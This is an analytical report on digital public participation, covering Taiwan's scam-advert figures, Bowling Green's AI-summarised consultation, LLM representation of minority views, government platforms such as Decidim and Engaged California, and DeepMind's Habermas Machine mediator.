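According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026), the ministry's scanning system detected 77,484 high-risk financial and investment advertisements in the worst week of 2024 and an average of about 388 a week in June 2026, a fall of more than 99%. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to about 670. Tang calls the problem of scam advertisements "all but solved".

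Comparing the worst week with a later average exaggerates the change. The ministry's announcement also leaves out the weeks in between, so it does not show how much of the fall came after 1 January 2025, when platforms had to start verifying advertisers. The series counts what the scanner finds, so it would also fall if scammers learned to avoid detection. In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs warned that fraudsters were rotating accounts and using AI to mass-produce new material. It asked platforms to add warnings to private messages and friend requests, which an advertisement scanner would not cover. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) had predicted that scammers would use shell companies abroad to get past identity checks.

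In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. The official figure would be expected to be larger because it covers two years and many measures, not just the early effect of one rule, but the gap is large enough to suggest that verification was not the main cause of the fall.

The other measures were substantial. The ministry had been scanning platforms for scams since December 2023, and in September 2024 it opened a website where the public could report them. By July 2026, people had sent in 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed 542,082 as fraud. The Executive Yuan's *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024), a cabinet statement, lists 17 rounds of police operations and 3,609 cases against criminal groups between June 2023 and October 2024. Over the same period, the authorities blocked 12.3 million malicious text messages,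 and bank staff stopped transfers worth NT$12.9 billion. Almost all of this happened before the identity checks became compulsory.

Scammers have kept trying to advertise in Taiwan. Meta reported removing 10.9 million scam advertisements there on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or nearly 90,000 a week on average. TikTok removed 45,063 after reports from the authorities in the six months to March 2026, or about 1,700 a week. TikTok's weekly figure is more than four times the ministry's weekly count of investment advertisements for June, although it includes other kinds of scam and covers earlier months. Tang's statement that people in Taiwan "just don't see any fraudulent advertisements anymore" is therefore an exaggeration, even if they see far fewer.

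Some of the scams also moved abroad. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to people elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. According to a company document from March 2025, the money had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the same would be true of the harm.

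## Bowling Green, Kentucky: AI summaries of a million votes

Advocates of deliberation technology argue that officials ignore consultations partly because they can't make sense of thousands of comments. Warren County, Kentucky, tested that argument in early 2025 with a consultation called "What Could BG Be?", which asked people in and around Bowling Green, its main city, what they wanted there over the next 25 years. In 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas, and an LLM sorted the ideas and summarised the results. The consultation was about local growth and did not affect how platforms behave, but it gave residents a large public forum outside social media.

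### Who took part

Warren County had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, its judge-executive (Kentucky's title for the elected head of a county government), had already recruited about 100 local leaders to plan for this growth in a project called BG 2050. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings, according to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. To hear from more people, the county and a local strategy firm, Innovation Engine, set up a website with Polis, the opinion-mapping program used in Taiwan's Uber consultation. Adults who lived, worked or spent time in the region could post ideas anonymously and vote on other people's, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*.

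Volunteers looked for participants in soup kitchens, flea markets, rural diners and international grocery stores. They spoke to Afghan Uber drivers and recently arrived Burmese refugees, and organisers took library iPads to areas where fewer people had access to technology.

Nobody knows how well this outreach worked, because the site stored no demographic data. During the campaign, Darshana Narayanan of The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledged that it was hard to tell who was taking part (Horowitz, 2025, *BG 2050*). Lukensmeyer (2026, *Democracy in Practice*) nevertheless writes that the participants closely mirrored the community, though the organisers kept no data that could confirm this. Turnout was about 5% of the county's population. Supporters often say that 10% of residents took part, but that figure uses the population of the city alone.

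Horowitz reports that by 7 March people had submitted about 5,500 statements, of which moderators had kept nearly 3,500. Moderators removed the rest mainly for repeating other statements. The site stopped taking new statements on 10 March and kept the final week for voting.

Removing duplicates saves voters' time, but it makes the number of ideas on a subject a poor guide to how many people raised it. The published results list 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities and only ten about mental health. If 50 people had asked for the same mental health clinic, moderators might have kept only one statement.

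### How Sensemaker wrote the results

Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, supplied the software that analysed the ideas. The tool, Sensemaker, runs on Google's Gemini models and has three main functions, which Jigsaw's *sensemaking-tools* describes:

1. It identifies the topics that the statements cover, unless the organisers supply their own list.
2. It assigns each statement to one or more topics.
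3. It combines the statements with the votes to write a summary, with an overview, the main themes, and areas of agreement and disagreement.

In Bowling Green, Sensemaker produced 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. This took a few minutes and would have taken people days or weeks, according to StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback*. The open question brought in subjects, such as schools, that were outside the eight themes local leaders had chosen, as GovTech's *Bowling Green, Ky., Used AI to Drive Public Engagement* reports.

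The public could read the results in Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025), which marks AI-written passages with an asterisk and advises readers to verify the conclusions before using them to make decisions. Many of those passages are too general to guide a decision. The housing summary lists calls for more varied and affordable homes, responsible development rules and solutions to homelessness, but does not show which policies residents would accept. The votes gave more detail, showing that residents broadly wanted more affordable housing but disagreed about rent regulation and mandates.

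Lukensmeyer is more impressed by how well the software handled local context. It identified a widespread wish for Bowling Green to build its own identity instead of imitating Nashville, the much larger city to the south. She thinks a generic tool would have missed this. The theme's inclusion in the summary is a good sign, though the model may only have had to repeat what residents had written.

### What 80% agreement meant

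The most widely reported result was the level of agreement. According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, 2,370 ideas, or 60% of the total, received at least 80% support. These included bringing more medical specialists to the area and reusing empty shops before building new ones.

Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* makes clear that the 80% refers only to the people who voted on a particular idea. The average participant voted on 131 ideas, about 3% of the list, so the average idea received 263 votes. If 80% of those voters agreed, the idea had the explicit support of about 210 of the 7,890 participants.

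Some ideas received far fewer votes. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) listed several that nobody had voted against, including affordable housing for young people, which had 29 agree votes. Even a random sample of 29 people would have a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points, and these voters had chosen to take part.

The small number of votes per person also makes the opinion groups less reliable, because Polis has to fill in the missing votes with averages. In a table of every participant's vote on every idea in Bowling Green, about 97% of the cells would be empty.

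Agreement was also easier because participants did not have to choose between projects, such as a park and a road, or say how much tax they would pay for either. Woodruff and Carlson's PBS report, *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people*, notes that some of the community's priorities were in tension. Residents strongly supported both protecting farmland and building more kinds of housing, for example, but their votes do not settle what to do with a particular field.

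Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis and LLM summaries create "illusions of consensus" by treating votes on isolated statements as agreements people reached together. She describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial because it could see no substantive connection between the statements the program had identified as consensus. Her research draws on developers' public remarks, media coverage and data from Polis conversations, so it does not establish how often organisers have this problem. But the objection fits Bowling Green, where residents approved many separate ideas without working out a plan that combined them.

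Gorman defends the format by arguing that anonymous voting made people judge an idea on its merits instead of by who had proposed it. That is an advantage over a meeting dominated by a few angry regulars. The format also gave planners a long list of ideas that few voters opposed, which is useful for deciding what to investigate first.

### From the votes to the county's plans

The BG 2050 volunteers worked in eight groups, with members from local businesses, schools, charities and public bodies. They reviewed the votes alongside their own ideas and made recommendations. Innovation Engine then combined these into nine priority initiatives, with guidance from a steering committee of county and city officials, a planner and a Chamber of Commerce representative. The Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, received the resulting strategic plan, Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026),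 on 30 April 2026.

The initiatives include childcare, career training, land use, health and help for start-ups. The plan gives no vote counts for its recommendations, so readers can't tell which ones came from the public and which from the volunteers. As a rough indication, five of the seven subjects that Innovation Engine had singled out as frequent topics in 2025 have a counterpart in the plan: family activities, county-wide development, grocery stores, the riverfront and walkability. The other two, flooding and traffic on Scottsville Road, do not appear, though they may still enter the separate land-use plan, which covers drainage and roads.

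Even a close match between the votes and a recommendation would not prove that the votes caused it, since the volunteers had been discussing the county's future before the consultation opened. Residents supported help for entrepreneurs, and the plan proposes business accelerators and investment funds. But nobody had asked them whether start-ups should come before roads, so the volunteers and organisers had to set the order of priorities themselves. Residents were less enthusiastic about promoting Bowling Green as an "AI capital". The plan does not adopt that slogan, though it proposes shared laboratories where companies could use AI and robotics.

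Officials link the riverfront to the consultation more often than any other project. According to Apolitical, its redevelopment had more than 80% support, and the county used this result in seeking federal money. But the county had already held many planning sessions about the riverfront, so the votes strengthened an existing project. The clearest new proposal is a riverfront amphitheatre for outdoor music, which County News reports the county is exploring because of the feedback. The strategic plan also mentions exploring an amphitheatre, but the county has not committed to building one.

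The consultation could have a more lasting effect through the comprehensive plan, which guides decisions about zoning and public investment. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) explains that planners and Innovation Engine reorganised the million votes into the categories that such a plan uses, including land use, housing and transport. They also created a "consensus index", which measures how evenly support for an idea is spread across the opinion groups. This lets planners distinguish ideas supported in every group from those that are popular overall but divisive.

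By summer 2026, the planners were drafting goals with members of the BG 2050 groups. They scheduled public meetings and further surveys for August through December, and expect to finish the plan by the end of 2027. The consultation has given planners material to work with but has not yet produced a new land-use policy.

Gorman had described the exercise to Horowitz as something decision-makers could "take a look at" to help them choose a direction. Bowling Green's participants had no promise that anyone would answer a popular idea, whereas on Taiwan's Join platform officials must give a reasoned reply to any petition with enough supporters.

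Participants were optimistic all the same. In a follow-up survey, 83% thought the exercise would lead to a better plan, according to Apolitical, and 96% of local leaders found that the report helped them speak for residents. These answers reflect expectations, since participants had no finished plan to judge. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer, told PBS that she had stopped engaging with planning meetings because development went ahead whatever she did, and that BG 2050 had got her involved again. Her account is persuasive, but she may not be typical, because the county lists her and two of the other three residents in the PBS report as members of the eight groups.

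### "We the People"

Jigsaw then tried a national version with much longer conversations. It worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation founded by Scott Rasmussen, on "We the People", which asked Americans what freedom and equality meant to them. The project recruited at least five people from each of the 435 congressional districts, and 2,409 took part, according to the Napolitan Institute's *Some Questions for Graham Platner* (2026).

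Participants answered an AI chatbot's questions in their own words, reacted to historic statements and responded to other people's views. They then voted on propositions that an AI system had drawn from all the conversations, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. The software had a larger role than in Bowling Green, where residents voted on statements that people had written. A later version of Jigsaw's *sensemaking-tools* can also pick out quotations, score them for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity, and rank its own propositions with a "simulated jury", in which software stands in for human voters.

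The conversations produced more than 1.6 million words in 2,700 hours, or about 660 words and 67 minutes per person. That November, the Napolitan Institute (2025) reported that most participants valued freedom and equality, while a small minority rejected them, and that 94% had felt represented in the conversation. Jigsaw found that nearly 80% thought they understood other people's views better. Its chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Semafor that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans had risen from 40% to 68% after an hour.

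That is a large rise, but the published figures include no comparison group. Some of it may have come from people enjoying an hour of attention, or wanting to give the organisers the answer they hoped for. The figures also don't show how long the feeling lasted.

The Napolitan Institute later turned the findings into a "declaration" of 27 shared ideals for the country's 250th anniversary in July 2026. According to Power 107's *AI polling*, Rasmussen argued that the results showed a "10-10-80 nation", in which small groups on the left and right reject the founding ideals and the other 80% hate political fighting. But questions about freedom and equality invite agreement more than questions about abortion or taxes do, since people can endorse equality and still disagree about nearly every law meant to promote it.

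WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* reports that Brett Guthrie, the member of Congress for Bowling Green, said the project helps lawmakers understand their districts. Five people are far too few to show what a district thinks, though they can offer a representative some interesting conversations. The declaration is a statement of ideals and contains no specific decision for Congress or any other body to take.

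### How well LLMs represent minority views

A summary can please most participants and still leave out unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most detailed test of this problem. The researchers asked ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and a different group of 300 Americans wrote opinions on each one. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries from the 3,000 opinions.

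Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and each judged a summary, with six people assigned to every summary. They rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. They also compared it with another summary on the same question.

To test more models than people could rate, the researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of these judgements. On the remaining 900, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM. They then used the small model to score summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs' overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the LLMs received more opinions, but levelled off at around 100.

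The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every LLM represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 equals roughly 0.6 points on the raters' original five-point scale. It is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 LLMs, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem.

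People can be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions whose content stood out from the rest. Most LLMs represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods identified largely different people. When the researchers selected opinions at random, keeping the same ratio of group sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain the result by itself.

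The scores still need careful interpretation. Some people who considered themselves a minority had written vague answers, such as being unsure what tariffs would do, which are hard to represent. The trained judge was also least reliable at ranking LLMs on representativeness, the quality used to measure the gap. The study compared LLMs with one another, not with human summarisers, who may also neglect unusual views. It tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, every model tested showed the same gap, which suggests a general weakness.

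The researchers did not test Sensemaker, though their 18 models included two versions of Gemini. Sensemaker has some advantages over an LLM that receives every opinion at once. It first divides statements into subtopics, which in Bowling Green averaged about 56 ideas each, and it can use the votes to identify where people disagree. But votes can also hide a minority's views. If Burmese refugees all supported an idea that most other voters rejected, the idea would just look unpopular. Without demographic data, nobody could check whether a particular community had been outvoted.

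### Ways to check a summary

Beth Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that shortening thousands of comments always determines which views officials see. She proposes that AI summaries be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, link to the underlying evidence and be open to challenge by the people they represent. She also says governments should show how the input affected their decisions.

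Linking each claim in a summary to the original comments and votes would let readers check its basis. If a summary said that residents want affordable housing for young people, a reader could follow the link to the 29-vote statement, see how few people had voted on it, and look for other statements that supported or contradicted the claim. Bowling Green came close to this by publishing the full data set. But the 2026 strategic plan does not link its recommendations to that data, so readers cannot trace how people, rather than software, selected the priorities.

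Preserving disagreement means reporting the ideas that divided people and each side's reasons, not only the ideas that nearly everyone liked. Sensemaker's report identified ideas with mixed support, and the planners' consensus index separates broad agreement from polarisation. Neither can fully explain a disagreement, because a vote on Polis comes without a reason. "We the People" collected reasons, but this took about an hour of each participant's time.

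A right to contest the summary would let participants point out what it had missed or distorted before officials used it. vTaiwan's volunteers already ask participants to check AI summaries. Warren County residents can comment on the draft goals of the comprehensive plan, so they can object to a policy but not necessarily to the account of their views behind it. When "We the People" asked participants whether they felt represented, 6%, or about 145 people, did not say yes. Under Noveck's standard, the organisers would ask those people what was missing and publish their objections or correct the summary.

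## Participation platforms run by governments: Barcelona, Brazil and California

Bowling Green's site collected votes for 33 days and then closed. Some governments have set up lasting websites where residents can propose policies, debate them and see what officials decide. Supporters argue that public debate needs places that no platform company owns. Although a government has no advertising to sell, it can defend its own policies by choosing convenient questions or ignoring unwelcome answers.

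An Italian case shows the risks of having a private firm run a political forum. *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms* (Li Vigni, 2026) compares four such tools and draws on 40 interviews with people involved in tools of this kind. One of the four was Rousseau, which Italy's Five Star Movement used for members' votes, including votes on joining a government coalition. The firm that provided Rousseau had sole control of the voter database and voting records, and the system had no way to audit results.

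### How a proposal moves through Decidim

Barcelona introduced Decidim, Catalan for "we decide", in 2015 under Mayor Ada Colau, who had become known through a movement of people struggling with their mortgages. Decidim is free software, and public institutions and developer cooperatives improve its code together. More than 450 Decidim sites now operate in 30 countries. Governments run about 60% of them and grassroots groups the rest.

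Decidim's main rules bind the organisations that run a site. Under its "social contract", they agree to keep the code open, leave a visible record of what happens to each contribution, give participants equal opportunities and protect their personal data. By contrast, a social media company's terms of service mostly set out what users must accept.

In Barcelona, a proposal goes through five steps, as Li Vigni describes them:

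1. A resident posts the proposal on the site.
2. Other residents and city staff discuss it, and label each argument as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.
3. The city checks that the proposal is legal and fits the administration's political programme.
4. Councillors evaluate it.
5. The city publishes a reasoned answer. If it accepts the proposal, it names the rule, article and paragraph that now contains the idea, or the existing plan that already did.

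Participants on Decidim can reply to one another, which Polis does not allow. Some of Decidim's founders found in a 2017 paper that giving people an explicit way to disagree led to more back-and-forth.

The third step gives the governing parties a veto over ideas that conflict with their programme, even popular ones. Spanish law also prevents the city from making the results binding. One interviewee told Li Vigni that the traceable answers were a way to compensate for this. Barcelona's residents can therefore expect an explanation but can't compel a decision, much like petitioners on Taiwan's Join platform.

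### Who takes part in Barcelona, and what the city accepts

Decidim Barcelona has more than 140,000 registered users, equal to about 8% of the city's population. It has hosted 109 completed processes, and 15 more are under way, but a typical process involves only a few dozen people, online and in person. Rousseau, a privately controlled platform, had a similar pattern. It had more than 180,000 registered users, and tens of thousands voted on the most prominent questions, but a draft law rarely attracted more than a few dozen comments.

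Public ownership has not brought in many previously uninvolved people. Li Vigni found that Decidim mainly attracts the most politically engaged residents of a city with a long activist tradition. The website reaches a younger group than the in-person meetings, where retired members of neighbourhood associations are more common.

Barcelona reports that it has approved more than 70% of citizens' proposals. Li Vigni points out that the figure includes proposals already in Colau's programme, so it overstates residents' influence. For example, if the city accepted 70 of 100 proposals but had already planned 50 of those 70, residents would have added only 20 ideas to its plans.

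Li Vigni still judges that Decidim comes closest of the four platforms to shared decision-making, because active residents can influence urban planning, municipal regulations and how public services work. Li Vigni bases this judgement on interviews, many with people who build or promote these tools. Better evidence is scarce throughout the field. In an earlier review of 179 cases of online participation, which Li Vigni cites, about 70% had no measure of their effect on decisions.

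### Brazil's national plan

In 2023, Brazil's federal government opened Brasil Participativo, a site built on the same Decidim software, to consult the public on its plan for 2024 to 2027, which sets national goals and guides spending. By the government's count, about 1.4 million people took part and submitted more than 8,000 proposals. There were roughly ten times as many participants as registered users in Barcelona, though they made up only about 0.7% of Brazil's population.

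The consultation had one practical advantage over Bowling Green's. Brazil's constitution requires a new plan every four years, so officials already had a document to write and a deadline for sending it to Congress. The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026) cites Brazil as a country that has run such experiments for over a decade. The 2023 turnout shows that a government-run site can attract many people, but turnout alone can't establish how much the plan changed, because ministries may already have intended to do much of what people proposed.

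### Engaged California after the Los Angeles fires

California created its programme, Engaged California, in February 2025, modelled on Taiwan's digital consultations. Its first subject was recovery from the Palisades and Eaton fires, which had devastated parts of the Los Angeles area that January. The state invited more than 3,000 affected people to take part. Just over 900 did so, according to an opinion article co-written by the director of the office that runs the programme (QOSHE's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*).

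Participants first rated the importance of ten topics and left 1,289 comments. A group of policy specialists, disaster-relief experts and community leaders then used generative AI to help turn the comments into 19 policy options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. New and returning participants discussed these options and voted on them. This gave the experts and the software more influence than writing a final summary would have, because any idea they left out would not be among the options.

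The 19 options received 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 each, which is less than a quarter of the 900 participants. People from the two fire zones agreed on the most urgent needs, which makes the result more credible, though all of them had chosen to take part. The table lists the five options that became the action plan, with examples of what officials offered in response. The percentages are average levels of support on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", so they may differ from the share of people in favour.

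| Priority | Average support | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% | A governor's order to speed up the work |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | A fire-code change to let people rebuild while water systems are still below standard |
| Strengthen emergency communication networks | 86% | An outside review of alerts and evacuation notices |
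| Create a catalogue of financial help | 82% | $3 billion in federal aid and loans, and over $100 million in mortgage relief |
| Provide teams to help with permits | 82% | One-stop centres that had helped more than 12,000 residents |

Some of these responses can't have resulted from the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on power lines in March 2025, the month residents began commenting. Other responses only partly match what residents asked for. Residents wanted communication networks that would work when mobile phone masts failed, but most of the official response concerned the wording, targeting and testing of alerts. They also wanted a directory of financial help, and officials mainly listed the money available, adding that the county was working to connect people with services.

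The permit centres fit the request better. In July 2025, before the platform's final comments were submitted, the California Governor's Office (2025) also credited the first phase with early actions such as faster permitting technology. Residents' comments may have helped officials notice where the process was failing, but Los Angeles had strong reasons to speed up permits anyway. The clearest achievement is that officials published a response to each priority.

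### California asks residents about AI

The second round, on government efficiency, was for state employees. More than 1,400 of them contributed 2,627 ideas, according to Government Technology, and the state sorted these into ten themes and 65 subthemes. The California Office of Data and Innovation says it did not rank the ideas because its data did not support a ranking. It recorded its LLM prompts and the model versions it used so that staff could audit the analysis later. The office reports that the ideas are informing projects including a fellowship scheme and a website on government results.

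In May 2026, the state opened the platform to every resident for a consultation on AI and work. This round is the most relevant to the power of technology companies, since the state can regulate the AI firms based there. Residents could answer a questionnaire until 2 July, and some then joined small online discussions with a facilitator. Officials used AI to sort the comments into categories and to search them with questions in ordinary language.

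The California Governor's Office promised that the discussion groups would reflect the state's workforce (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). But the organisers drew the members by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and wanted to take part, so the lottery could not correct for who had volunteered (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). Although the platform was open to everyone, just over 2,700 people took part in the round as a whole, or fewer than one in 10,000 Californians (Engaged California, *What we heard*).

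California published its report on 13 October 2026. The best-supported themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how to use AI safely. One participant wanted AI companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted to compel them to "open up their black box" (Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)).

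Newsom's office promises that the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions" and add to the governor's existing AI policies. Those policies include SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, which Newsom signed in 2025, before this consultation began. The report came out less than two months ago, so it is too early to say whether it will lead to new obligations for AI companies. A bill about the programme, AB 2103, provides for regular reports on who took part in each consultation and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. These would make it much easier to tell whether policy changes resulted from the consultations.

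In 2026, 40 residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, were chosen by lot and spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations after more than 1,000 hours of work in total, or at least 25 hours each. This was far more time than a questionnaire requires, and members could weigh benefits such as better services against problems such as bias and the environmental cost of data centres.

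With only 40 members, the assembly is better evidence of what residents conclude after study than of how opinion divides across the whole county. Its subject also suits local action, because a county can change its own use of AI without regulating a company. County officials still decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

### What governments use AI for

California's use of AI to sort comments is typical. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, part of a 2026 study with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and divides them into nine types. The most common are "sense-making" (which includes synthesising comments), chatbots and automatic translation. The paper draws its cases from desk research and cautions that the results may not hold for AI in public participation generally.

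Governments commonly use AI in public participation to save staff time or to include people who would otherwise be left out. Officials in Cambridge, England, estimated that an AI tool halved the time they needed to analyse comments on a planning code. In Bogotá, a chatbot helps residents use the city's participation site. The European Union used automatic translation to let people contribute to its Conference on the Future of Europe in any of its 24 official languages.

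The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. The developers of an AI tool called Consult estimate that it could save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation used it. In tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well but was poor at detecting the ones it had missed. Human reviewers would also have difficulty finding omissions, because they would have to read the original responses, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

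AI agents that could manage a whole consultation or speak for individual citizens are still very rare. The study also describes less common tools that run live discussions or simulate the effects of a policy. Helsinki, for example, used an image generator to help residents and businesses picture new uses for three streets that the city was closing to cars for the summer.

The OECD finds that researchers widely agree AI cannot fix the weak connection between consultations and decisions. This weakens the argument that officials ignore the public partly because they can't process what people tell them. Faster analysis removes that excuse, but officials still need a reason to act on the results. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021.

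### Dependence on commercial services

A publicly run forum can still rely on private companies. The site Decidim's developers use to coordinate their work is hosted on Heroku, a commercial cloud service, after a public tender by Barcelona's city council. The developers use Google for email and store their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Li Vigni attributes these choices to limited resources, since the association behind Decidim has only one system administrator. New York City's Decidim site uses Google's translation software. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) lists dependence on proprietary systems and a lack of AI expertise in public bodies among the main risks.

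This dependence gives a supplier less power than a social media company has. A hosting firm can raise its prices or withdraw its service, but it doesn't decide which proposals residents see, and a city with the source code can move the site to another host. An AI supplier whose model groups the comments or writes the summary could have more influence.

Governments still use commercial platforms to reach the public. Bogotá offers its chatbot through Meta's WhatsApp, and the office of Slovakia's former president used AI moderation to keep abuse off the president's social media accounts. Barcelona and California measure their own platforms by users, comments, votes and proposals. These figures don't measure whether people rely less on commercial feeds for news or argument, and a large shift away from those feeds is unlikely because most consultations involve few people.

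## The Habermas Machine and other AI mediators

An AI mediator drafts the statement on which a group tries to agree, whereas governments mostly use AI to sort what people have already told them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested on thousands of people in Britain. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and ended up less divided. The team named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberation. Habermas objected, and critics who draw on his work doubt that the process counts as deliberation.

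### From private opinions to a group statement

The system copies a technique called caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Participants never address one another. In the main experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
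2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. Another model, called a personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, going by that person's written opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule, and keeps the winner. It runs this simulated election several times to produce a short list.
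5. Participants rank the statements on the short list themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The LLM uses the critiques to write revised statements, which go through another simulated election and another real vote. Participants then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind LLM. The developers trained them on discussions among 2,473 earlier volunteers. For the reward model, they broke each volunteer's ranking into pairs and adjusted the model's scores until they fitted the choices people had made:

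chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers statement A to statement B depends only on the gap between the two statements' scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. The software then ranks the statements by score, so a narrow predicted preference counts as much in the simulated election as an overwhelming one.

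### Choosing a statement by the Schulze method

Suppose the LLM has written three statements about the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 for all elections, B would try this in local elections first, and C would keep it at 18. The reward model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
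| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time. B beats A 3–2, because both supporters of C prefer B to A. B also beats C 3–2, because both supporters of A prefer B to C. B therefore wins, though only one person puts it first. Counting first choices would instead produce a tie between A and C. An instant run-off would eliminate B and transfer its one vote to A, which would win 3–2.

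Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Seven people might prefer X to Y by 5–2, Y to Z by 5–2, and Z to X by 4–3. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins is only as strong as its narrowest win. X beats Z through Y by 5–2, which outweighs Z's direct win of 4–3, so X comes first.

The developers chose this method because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote. When an LLM writes 16 statements from the same five opinions, some are likely to be very similar. If the voting-age group counted only first choices, a near-copy of A could take one of A's two supporters and leave C in the lead.

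But the rule does not protect minorities by itself. A statement that three of the five people rank first will beat every rival by at least 3–2, no matter how much the other two dislike it. Community Notes and Polis, by contrast, score a statement by its support in different camps. Any protection for minorities in the Habermas Machine has to come from how the LLM words the statements and responds to critiques.

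The simulated election also depends on accurate predictions. If the model predicted the ranking C-A-B for one of the people who would choose C-B-A, A would beat both rivals and B might never reach the short list. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws attention to this design choice, in which the machine infers preferences that other systems collect directly. In a 2026 follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misjudge people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

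Even with perfect predictions, the system could only choose the best of the candidate statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which looks for a suitable voting rule for such systems, points out that the number of possible statements is enormous and often infinite. In the original experiments, the developers barred exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary the candidates.

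### The 2024 results

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 people, and the results appeared in October 2024. The comparison with human mediators used only 439 of the participants, in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, received some training and was promised a bonus for every statement the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time.

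The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the study did not test professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine wrote a statement in seconds while people took several minutes.

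Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three rounds of testing with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions came from a machine that had not seen the critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques above those that did not.

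To measure division, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", and took the difference between the percentages on each side. A group of five that splits 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first round of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

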